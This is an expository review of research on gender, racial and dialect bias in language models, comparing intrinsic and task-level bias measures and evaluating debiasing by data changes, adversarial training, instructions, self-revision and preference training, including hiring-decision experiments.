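In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) made three debiased versions of each of seven masked language models, one with counterfactual data, one with dropout, and one by projecting gender information out of every layer. They then fine-tuned all 28 models, including the seven originals, for three tasks: predicting occupations in Bias in Bios, rating how similar two sentences are, and inference. In the similarity task, a model should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally close to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". In the inference task, it should find that "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel".

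Debiasing generally improved the intrinsic scores. It also reduced bias in the similarity task, but tended to increase it in the other two.

The researchers compared the measures with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.53 means the measures agree on about 76% of pairs. The table gives τ before and after fine-tuning. AULA is an intrinsic measure that gives the model the whole sentence instead of hiding words.

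| | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | −0.02, 0.24 | −0.17, −0.17 | −0.20, 0.11 |
| Similarity | 0.53, 0.38 | −0.08, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.16, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.17 |

Only three of the 18 correlations are statistically significant: those between StereoSet and similarity before and after fine-tuning, and the one between AULA and inference before fine-tuning. If the intrinsic measures had failed only because they did not capture bias in the task data, the correlations should have risen after fine-tuning on those data, but they rose in only three of nine cases.

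Kaneko and colleagues measured bias in two of the models and their debiased versions every 500 training steps during fine-tuning. Bias increased in all three tasks, in the debiased versions as well as the originals. They attribute the increase to the task data. The texts can contain stereotypes, and a label can add one to a harmless text, for example by marking "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking".

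Their evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. All three data sets contain more masculine than feminine words, and the number of models that became more biased rose with the imbalance. But three data sets would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The more lopsided data sets were also larger, ranging from 5,700 examples for similarity to 392,700 for inference, so longer training could explain the pattern equally well.

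### How much the task data explain

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used RoBERTa to separate the effects of pretraining and task data more directly. One task was to predict occupations from the biographies with pronouns removed. They measured intrinsic bias by how much more probable "she" was than "he" in sentences such as "___ is a surgeon", after correcting for each pronoun's probability when the occupation is hidden. They measured extrinsic bias by the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates.

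SentenceDebias lowered the intrinsic measure, but after fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even when the researchers subtracted the gender component 50 times, which reverses it instead of removing it, the gender gaps across the 28 occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unmodified model.

They also skipped pretraining and trained RoBERTa from random weights on the biographies alone. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, so training on the biographies alone was enough to produce nearly the same pattern of bias.

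A regression gave similar results. The ratio of true-positive rates rose 6.5% with a 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation's biographies. It changed by only 0.5%, and in the wrong direction, when the pronoun measure fell by 0.3, about as much as debiasing lowered it for nurses. Pretraining mattered more in the other task, classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic. There, false positives for comments mentioning a group rose 3.7% with a typical increase in the model's negative associations with that group, and 6.3% with a 10% increase in the share of such comments that were toxic in the training data.

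These figures don't show how much of a classifier's bias comes from pretraining and how much from task data, because the regression compares changes on different scales. They do help explain a potentially misleading correlation of 0.43 in the ordinary RoBERTa model, where occupations with more intrinsic bias also tended to have larger gaps after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to a common cause, since the pretraining text and the biographies contain the same stereotypes.

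### Debiasing that did carry over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence on the other side in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task with debiasing, discarded its classifier, and then fine-tuned the encoder on another data set without debiasing. Their debiasing methods were adversarial training and a penalty on how much removing a word such as "Muslim" changes the prediction.

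The table shows three of these transfers. For hate speech, the measure adds up the absolute differences between the false-positive rate for each group's sentences and the overall rate, so lower is better. For toxicity, it is the percentage of tweets in African-American English that the model correctly labels non-toxic, assuming that all of them are harmless.

| First data set, second data set | Second only | Both, no debiasing | Both, debiasing on first | Second only, with debiasing |
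|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: Stormfront, Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech: Gab, Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Toxicity: two sets of tweets | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 77.5% |

The hate speech experiments used the penalty, and most of the improvement came from training on additional data. Debiasing contributed only 1.8 of the 7.8 points gained on Gab, less than the spread between runs. Debiasing directly on the second data set worked much better than debiasing on the first. The toxicity experiments used adversarial training, and nearly all of the improvement came from debiasing. In those experiments, debiasing on the first data set worked better than debiasing on the second.

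Jin and colleagues suggest that the penalty's effect survives because a word such as "Muslim" has little influence on a debiased encoder's prediction, and small changes to the weights hardly alter that influence. Further training therefore changes it little, at least at first. But freezing the encoder to protect the effect usually gave worse results. On the toxicity task, the share of tweets correctly left unflagged fell from 81.2% to 64.8%, possibly because a frozen encoder has to rely on simple cues.

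The method was less reliable when one encoder was used to address several kinds of bias. An encoder trained on Stormfront and toxic tweets with both debiasing methods scored 21.3 on Gab, worse than with no first task. Transferring from occupation prediction to coreference also did no better than training on coreference alone.

Kaneko and colleagues dismiss these findings as limited to one model and two data sets about gender. Jin and colleagues did use only one model, but they used six data sets, four of which concern mentions of groups or dialect. A better explanation of the disagreement is that Jin and colleagues debiased a classifier for a related task, while the other teams changed word associations. A classifier that learns from Stormfront posts not to treat "Muslim" as a sign of hate speech can apply that directly to posts on Gab. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) provides some evidence that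 changing associations can work too, because manipulating gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM language model affected its bias in later use.

### Better measures and balanced test sets

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov reversed the usual experiment in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). They debiased RoBERTa by changing the task's training data, then examined its representations. As well as CEAT, they measured compression, which shows how easily a probe learns to predict gender from the representations. They trained the probe on growing portions of the data and counted the bits needed to correct its predictions on the rest. A compression of 4 means the gender labels take a quarter of the bits they would without the representations.

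In coreference, compression explained 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences, while CEAT explained 25%. But the 82% figure depends mostly on a single contrast, because the models formed only two clusters. Those trained with counterfactual data had a compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points.

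For occupation classification, compression was more informative about the results after retraining. The researchers froze each debiased encoder and retrained only the classifier on the original, unbalanced biographies. The table shows how closely the gaps in true-positive rates followed the share of women in each occupation.

| Training data for the encoder | Compression | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
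|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Fewer examples of the larger gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Extra copies for the smaller gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples of the overrepresented gender looked like the best debiasing method until the encoder was reused with a new classifier. The original classifier had learned not to use gender, but the encoder's output still contained information about it. This fits the earlier finding that a model can make fair decisions without hiding the attribute, and shows that such fairness may be lost when the classifier is replaced.

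Steed and colleagues had found almost no effect from balancing the biographies. They had already removed the pronouns, which may have left less for balancing to correct. Orgad and colleagues balanced biographies that still contained pronouns.

The test data can also obscure a correlation. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to detect toxic comments. Their test set contained different comments about each group, so a gap between groups could reflect the comments instead of the model. They balanced it by rewriting each comment to mention the other groups. BERT's gap in true-positive rates between men and women then fell from 11.1 points to 3.6, with no change to the model.

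On the balanced set, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated positively with all three measures of unfairness, but on the original set no consistent pattern appeared. This is only weak evidence that unbalanced test sets hid a real relationship, because on the balanced set SEAT scores correlated negatively with unfairness and StereoSet scores correlated inconsistently, and there were only nine combinations of model and attribute.

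Despite the positive correlation, applying SentenceDebias before fine-tuning failed in most cases to improve fairness for the attribute it targeted. For gender in BERT, the true-positive gap rose from 3.6 points to 4.9. Training on comments rewritten to mention each group reduced the gap to 0.5, but Elsafoury and colleagues had rewritten the test comments in the same way, which gave this method an advantage.

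### Prompted models

In most of these experiments, researchers trained a model for each task, but many developers now only write a prompt. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias carries over when a model is only prompted. They used four open models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B) and 3,160 sentences, half of them ambiguous, in which "he" or "she" refers to one of two occupations.

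They avoided mismatched measures by using selection bias throughout. An occupation's selection bias is how much more often the model chooses it when the pronoun is "he" than when it is "she". The intrinsic version uses the model's direct continuation of the text, and the extrinsic version uses its answer to a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples in the prompt.

Across 40 occupations, intrinsic and extrinsic bias correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when the researchers varied the number of examples from 20 to 100 and changed how stereotypical the examples were. In a separate question-answering test, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The researchers tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

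A high correlation means that the same occupations remain biased in the same direction, not that the bias remains equally large. If biases of +40, −10 and −30 points all shrank by half, the correlation would be exactly 1. The larger Llama model's average selection bias shrank similarly, from 22.0 points in direct continuation to 9.9 with a question. In Falcon it fell only from 29.5 to 28.2.

Using one measure also makes a high correlation less surprising, because the same model resolves the same sentences in two formats. The result does not show that a StereoSet score would predict bias in another task. Sivakumar and colleagues say they found a correlation, not a cause. They reasonably suggest that developers correct bias before prompting, but they did not test this by debiasing a pretrained model.

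### Two sources of the same bias

Bias can carry over from pretraining even when debiasing the pretrained model does not help, because the task data can supply the same bias again. The clearest evidence is a toxicity experiment in which Steed and colleagues removed every mention of terms such as "gay" from the comments used to train two models, one pretrained and one started from random weights. The table shows how closely each model's pattern of false positives matched that of the ordinary model.

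| | Terms left in the training data | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Ordinary model | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

A pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and cleaning the task data did not remove this pattern, which the model had learned from the web. A model without pretraining learned much the same pattern from the comments in the task data, even when few of them mentioned the term. The pattern disappeared only when both sources were removed, so someone who removed only one would see little improvement and might wrongly conclude that that source had no influence.

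Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, and the only task data the model sees is any examples in the prompt. Its bias therefore comes mainly from pretraining. This is why bias measured in the pretrained model can correlate strongly with bias on tasks under prompting but weakly after fine-tuning, when the model can relearn bias from task data. Debiasing can also fail because it was superficial to begin with, as Gonen and Goldberg found for word embeddings.

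### Unlearning stereotypes before decisions on tabular data

If task data can restore a bias, debiasing a language model before fine-tuning should achieve little. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, report a more favorable result. They debiased Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", for which the possible answers are "women" and "men". Let p_s be the probability of the stereotypical answer and p_a that of the other. Training minimizes

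λ₁·log p_s − λ₂·log p_a + λ₃·(p_s − p_a)² + λ₄·D

averaged over the questions. The first two terms make the stereotype less probable and the alternative more probable. The squared term penalizes any difference between them, so that the model doesn't simply adopt the opposite stereotype. D measures how far the model's answers to neutral prompts have moved from the original ones.

The formula does not guarantee balance, because when the two answers are equally probable, the squared term is zero but the first two terms still favor the alternative. In theory, the reward from those two terms can grow without limit as the stereotype's probability approaches zero, while the squared term can never exceed λ₃. In practice, the result depends on the weights and on when training stops.

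The researchers then used the models to make predictions from three tabular data sets, including Adult, a census data set on employment, and German Credit, which concerns loan applicants. They either trained a separate classifier on the language model's representations or fine-tuned the language model itself. They chose the final version of each classifier by accuracy alone, so they were not selecting for fairness. Debiasing reduced intrinsic gender bias, and in most settings it also made the predictions fairer by demographic parity, equalized odds or equal accuracy, without a significant loss of accuracy.

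Arzaghi and colleagues changed the models and measured the effect instead of only comparing scores, so their result is direct evidence that intrinsic debiasing can make decisions fairer. It may have worked better than SentenceDebias did for Steed and colleagues because the questions concerned the same subjects as the decisions, money and work. Cao and colleagues had found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures agree better when they concern the same kind of bias. But the models, data and debiasing method also differed, so the comparison can't establish the reason. Adding counterfactual data for the task or correcting the model's outputs made the predictions fairer still, which suggests that debiasing the language model had not removed all of the bias.

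## 2023 to 2026: debiasing chat models by instruction and further training

Most of the methods described so far need access to a model's weights or internal representations, which users of commercial chat models usually don't have. Developers who have the weights may still find retraining too expensive. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, give cost as the reason researchers moved from fine-tuning, which was common for BERT-sized models, to debiasing large models through prompts.

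Adversarial debiasing also suits chat models poorly. A text classifier usually bases its decision on a single representation of the text, but a chat model computes one for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, so removing an attribute from one representation may leave it in the others. Equalized odds also requires a true label, which open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a summary, don't have.

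### Adversarial training on a chat model

Researchers still use adversaries, though often on older kinds of model. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, from October 2026, applies gradient reversal to a RoBERTa encoder. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* is a better test for chat models because it applies the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to summarize hospital stays. A hospital system might store the vectors that the model computes from a patient's notes, for search or auditing, and people who aren't allowed to read the notes could still learn about the patient from the vectors. The researchers therefore trained the adversary to predict the patient's recorded race from one vector, that of the prompt's last token. They kept the language model's original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights.

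With five equally common groups, chance accuracy is 20%. A linear attacker identified race correctly 23.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 20.3% after adversarial training, and the summaries remained almost as similar to those written by hospital staff as before. But there had been little leakage to remove, and the confidence intervals for the two figures overlap slightly. An attacker using the average of all the prompt's vectors could still identify race about 32% of the time. When the researchers applied the adversary to this average instead, the attacker's accuracy fell only to 30.8%.

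Training was as delicate as in 2018. Another 800 steps with the same settings raised the attacker's accuracy from 20.3% to 22.7%. The largest adversarial weight halved the summaries' similarity score, but the attacker's accuracy was still 22.8%.

An attacker could predict race more accurately from the summaries than from the guarded vector. Accuracy from the text alone was 29.9%, compared with 30.6% without any fine-tuning and 29.8% for summaries written by people. The study is about privacy and does not test whether decisions about patients became fairer.

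The researchers also tried telling the model to be neutral about demographics. The linear attacker still reached 23.4%, and 46% of the summaries contained terms such as "race" or "racial identity", mostly because those terms were in the instruction.

### Instructions not to discriminate

Instructions work better when the aim is to change a decision. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested them on Claude 2.0, a chat model from their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write questions about decisions such as whether to approve a loan, offer a job or grant parole, and kept 70 in which "yes" was good for the person concerned. They then filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for a total of 9,450 prompts.

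Their discrimination score compares the log-odds of "yes" for a group with those for a baseline, a 60-year-old white man:

score = average of log(p / (1 − p)) for the group − the same average for the baseline

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to "yes". A score of 0 means no difference on average. If the model gives the baseline person a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means it gives the other person a 73% chance.

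Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and disfavored people over 60. The racial and gender effects were smaller when only a name indicated race and gender, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

Tamkin and colleagues then added sentences to the prompts. Two additions worked especially well. One stated that considering protected characteristics is illegal. The other explained that a technical quirk had put those characteristics in the profile, and asked the model to decide as if they had been removed. With either addition, the score averaged over seven attributes was about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 54%. However, rewording the questions without adding any instruction changed the score by comparable amounts. Emotional wording tended to increase it, and presenting the facts as a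 formal list tended to reduce it.

The researchers also checked whether the instructions had distorted the decisions, and found a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. But correlation does not detect an equal shift in every decision. If an instruction added 3 to the log-odds of every decision, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though a 50% chance of approval would have become 95%.

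### What the model would have decided without knowing

Christian and Mazor (2026) measured such shifts directly in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They rewrote 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios so that the versions differed only in race, gender and the grammar that depends on them. They also wrote a blinded version of each scenario that left out race and used "they" as the pronoun. The table shows the average absolute difference, in log-odds, between the models' answers and their answers to the blinded version.

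| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewrite the scenario without them, then answer | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The first three only partly reduced the differences between groups, and both models still favored Black people. The last one left no significant difference between groups, but it changed decisions about all of them, making GPT-4.1 more likely to say "yes" and Qwen less likely.

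Some biases also reversed direction, which the averages don't show. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 in log-odds, but it favored women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender. Large differences in log-odds don't always matter in practice. A rise from 6 to 9.85 is as large as GPT-4.1's average difference without an instruction, but it raises the probability of "yes" only from 99.8% to 99.99%.

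Christian and Mazor's own remedy was to let the model send a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. When they gave the models the answer from a correctly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and the prompts they wrote often still contained "he" or "she". Blinding also leaves in proxies for the removed information, and a real application contains more of them than these short scenarios do.

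Anti-bias instructions have also failed in realistic hiring prompts, and Sivakumar and colleagues found none that worked consistently across models.

### BBQ and the effect of wording

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, is a common test of bias in chat models. Each item has a short scenario, a question and three possible answers: two people from different groups, and "unknown". In an invented example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi with an app, and the question is who was having trouble with the phone. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't say, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that gives the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype. Each scenario comes with a negative question, like this one, and a non-negative one, such as who was good with the phone.

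For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotypical answers / all answers that name a person − 1)

If a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions, gives the stereotypical answer to 8 and the opposite answer to 2, its score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.06, or 6%. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, so the disambiguated questions are needed to detect a model that refuses to name anyone even when the text gives the answer.

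*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) measured bias separately for the negative and non-negative questions in eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Bias was on average twice as high with negative questions, and up to four times as high for some attributes. For disability, Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.1% with negative questions and 0.9% with non-negative ones, so testing it with only non-negative questions would have made it look almost unbiased.

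Positively worded requests sometimes draw more harmful responses than negatively worded ones. On a set of requests that invite stereotypes, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 6.3% of the positive ones and 3.2% of the negative ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that harmful stereotypes are harder for models to recognize when they sound like praise. They also reversed Tamkin and colleagues' questions so that "no" became the good outcome. Gemma-3-12B favored non-binary people over men with the positive wording (a score of 0.22) but favored men with the negative wording (−0.25).

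Their remedy, also called DeFrame, has the model restate the question with the opposite wording, write guidelines for answering both versions fairly, and revise its first answer. It reduced the average bias score on BBQ by 93% and the gap between wordings by 92%, but takes four model calls per question. These results cover only ambiguous questions, so a model that had just become more reluctant to name anyone would also have scored better.

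Developers also report BBQ results. Anthropic includes the test in the system cards it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic states that both generally perform much like earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity. BBQ may leave little room for improvement in such comparisons, because even small open models now do well on it. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B answered 95.2% of the questions correctly without debiasing.

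### Asking a model to revise its answer

Another approach is to have the model answer first and then ask it to check the answer for bias. Feng and colleagues tried this on four open models, using six fairness tests, a science test and a mathematics test. All four models got worse, and Qwen3-8B lost the most, 13.5 points on average. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B; higher scores are better.

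| Test | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 69.8 | 50.2 |
| UnQover (stereotypes in questions without a clear answer) | 33.5 | 57.8 |
| Income prediction | 21.6 | 6.9 |
| Credit prediction | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Toxic comments | 67.3 | 29.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 54.2 | 51.0 |
| Science | 78.6 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics | 81.8 | 67.2 |
| Average | 52.3 | 42.8 |

The average score fell by 9.5 points, with average drops of 10.7 on the two ability tests and 9.2 on the fairness tests. Mathematics problems contain little bias to correct, so the request to check for bias seems to have made the model abandon good answers of all kinds, rather than making it more biased across the board. The same hesitancy may have raised the score on UnQover, the only one that improved.

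Feng and colleagues also made models begin their reasoning with a stereotype, for example that a chief executive needs to be dominant, so a male candidate is more suitable. The models wrote a word such as "wait" or "but" in 12% to 33% of cases, which suggests that they had detected a problem. They usually still reached the stereotypical conclusion.

A more specific request can work much better. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype in its answer, explains why it may be wrong, and replaces it with a neutral or evidence-based statement. In another, it imagines someone who contradicts the stereotype. They tested three models, again including Llama-3.1-8B, on five bias benchmarks. The two versions of their method that included revision ranked first and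 second on every model, ahead of 11 earlier methods. Fine-tuning a model on examples of the techniques without asking it to revise brought only modest gains.

Feng and colleagues report the share of correct answers, while Raj and colleagues measure the distance from an unbiased score. On CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a damaged model can also approach that score, but Raj and colleagues checked for such damage and found that reasoning accuracy mostly held up. The most likely explanation for the disagreement between the two studies is the difference in their requests, since Raj and colleagues told the model what to look for and what to do about it.

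### Preference training

Developers who can change the weights often use preference training. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and train the model to favor the better one. In a common version, direct preference optimization, the loss is −log σ(r), with

r = β·log[P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)] − β·log[P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)]

P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this training. At the start, r is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 0.1, r is 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. For debiasing, the worse answer contains a stereotype. This method changes only how likely the model is to give each answer, whereas adversarial debiasing requires the model to hide people's gender or race.

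Feng and colleagues' Self-Debias, which is unrelated to the 2021 method of the same name, applies this loss to the part of an answer that follows the first biased step, so that training doesn't penalize the sound reasoning before it. A second term discourages the model from improving only on easy examples. It uses the index

J = (Σ rᵢ)² / (B · Σ rᵢ²)

for a batch of B examples. Four examples with r = 1 each give J = 1. If one has r = 4 and the others 0, J is only 0.25. Training increases J, which spreads the improvement more evenly.

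Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 BBQ questions with explanations written by GPT-4o, teaching it to answer well and to correct biased answers. Afterwards, they ran two more rounds of preference training on answers the model itself had generated and corrected. The average over the eight tests changed as follows.

| Stage | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5 | 52.3 |
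| After fine-tuning on corrected answers | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| After preference training | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| After two rounds on its own answers | 81.7 | 81.4 |

Asking the models to revise their answers had hurt before training but helped slightly afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain, and preference training on the prepared pairs added only 0.2 points. The improvement also extended beyond fairness. Qwen's science score rose by 9.4 points, more than its score on any fairness test except credit prediction.

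BBQ results are weak evidence for this method because the model was trained on BBQ questions. On 1,000 questions, the original Qwen3-8B made 89 errors. Feng and colleagues found stereotyped reasoning in 29% of them, or about 26, so most of the original model's mistakes did not visibly come from stereotypes. After training, it made 26 errors, about 6 of them with such reasoning.

### Less overt bias, but not less covert bias

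BBQ names the groups openly, so a model can learn to answer cautiously whenever one appears. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models on texts where only the way of writing suggests the writer's race. They used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in standard American English. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins with "I am". They asked five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to describe or judge each text's writer, using prompts that did not mention race.

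The models associated the dialect with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in psychology experiments since 1933. When asked openly about Black people, the models gave more positive associations, especially the newer models. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. Choosing between life in prison and death for murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others to death.

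Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what training on human feedback had changed. The training weakened the overt stereotypes but had no clear effect on the covert ones.

The models had to choose a verdict based on a single tweet, which no court would do, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would harm a defendant whose file contained real evidence. The models may also have reacted to informal or nonstandard English in general. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian and Indian English and found similar but weaker effects, so this explains at most part of the result.

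Claude 2.0 and GPT-4.1 favored people whom the prompt described as Black, while the models Hofmann and colleagues tested disfavored people who wrote in a dialect associated with Black Americans. The models and tasks differ, but a company that checked only for bias based on stated race could decide that it needed to reduce an advantage for Black people, and miss the disadvantage for people who write in the dialect.

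Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a psychological test of implicit bias. They gave eight chat models two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work, and asked them to write one of the names next to each word. The bias score is

(share of Ben's words that are about work) + (share of Julia's words that are about home) − 1

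If Ben gets seven work words and one home word, and Julia gets the reverse, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. An even split gives 0. In a second test, the models had to make decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on careers and which should lead one on family life. The models showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in both tests, although they appeared unbiased on standard benchmarks.

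The word test resembles the intrinsic measures that predicted task behavior poorly in earlier models. A model may also give a familiar association between names and words when prompted for one, without using it anywhere else. The decision test partly addresses this, and Bai and colleagues found that the word test predicted the decision test's results better than an embedding-based measure did. But both tests force a choice between two people. The researchers chose this design because comparisons reveal implicit bias more readily than separate evaluations do, so the results may overstate the bias of a system that scores applicants one at a time.

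In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined why the two kinds of bias diverge. They compared models before and after alignment, the further training that makes a language model behave like a helpful, inoffensive assistant, and found that alignment increased implicit bias. In ambiguous contexts, where "black" could be a color or a race, the aligned models were less likely to represent race in their early layers. The researchers suggest that, as a result, the models' learned caution about race was never triggered. Making the models represent race more strongly reduced the implicit bias, whereas an adversary or an eraser would have made them represent it less strongly.

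### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. In the United States, for instance, men have to register for a possible military draft and women do not. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognize such cases, using about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some of the questions are about facts, such as the law, and others are about values, such as whether it is more harmful to call a Muslim a terrorist than to call a girl one.

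They scored the models in two ways. The first score is the share of cases calling for a distinction in which the model makes the right one, so a model that always treats groups alike fails on it. The second is the share of the model's distinctions that were appropriate, so a model that always distinguishes between groups does badly on it.

Across ten models, good scores on existing fairness tests did not ensure a good score on this one, and prompts meant to reduce bias could make models worse at recognizing relevant differences. Ambiguous BBQ questions can't reveal this problem, because their correct answers never depend on the group. Blinding would also hide relevant differences, since a copy of a model that isn't given a person's sex can't determine whether that person has to register for the draft. The value questions are harder to score than the legal ones, because people disagree about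 when different treatment is fair.

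## 2024 to 2026: tests with realistic hiring decisions

Tamkin and colleagues tested their anti-bias instructions on short scenarios. An employer's prompt may also describe the company and the job, and tell the model to be strict because many people have applied. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when a prompt includes such details.

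### Adding company details

The test used 111 real résumés from information technology, each in four versions with names and pronouns suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. For each version, a model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get an interview. Bias is the difference between two groups' interview rates, in percentage points.

Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. One reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, one came from Tamkin and colleagues, and one told the model to check for hidden assumptions. The longest explained principles of fair hiring and warned against favoring any group. The realistic prompts also included the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, and some added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The models were Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2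 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, all released between mid-2024 and May 2025.

With simple prompts, the racial gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 2 points or less in every model tested. Gender gaps were similarly small except in GPT-4o, which favored women by 3.8 points. When the prompt included details about Meta, every model favored Black candidates, by 2.1 to 11.6 points in the open models and 6.6 to 8.9 points in the commercial ones. With some instructions, the gap reached almost 15 points. The models also favored women on average, by smaller margins.

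Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text, since those might have caused the preference, but the gaps stayed about as large. The gaps were also in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir.

Most of the racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, although GPT-4o still favored Black candidates by 3.8 points. Adding the top-10% rule brought back gaps of about 5 to 8 points.

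Karvonen and Marks conclude that details in a prompt interact unpredictably, but the model's strictness is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Where the gaps were small, the models accepted at least three quarters of the candidates on average, and a slight preference changes few decisions when nearly everyone is accepted. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates when given simple prompts but only 40% when the prompts included Meta's details. Its preference with simple prompts was about 0.17 in log-odds, which raises an 86% chance of an interview by 2 percentage points and a 34% chance by 4. The gap with Meta's details was 11.6 points, so strictness accounts for about a third of it, and the details must also have strengthened the preference.

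### College names and written reasons

To test a proxy for race, Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and the smaller Gemma-3 each favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points, and the other two open models favored them by 2 to 3 points.

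The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so the gap might not be about race. The best evidence that it is about race is that the edit described below, which shifts the models' internal signal for race, also removed most of this gap. The researchers had found that signal in unrelated text.

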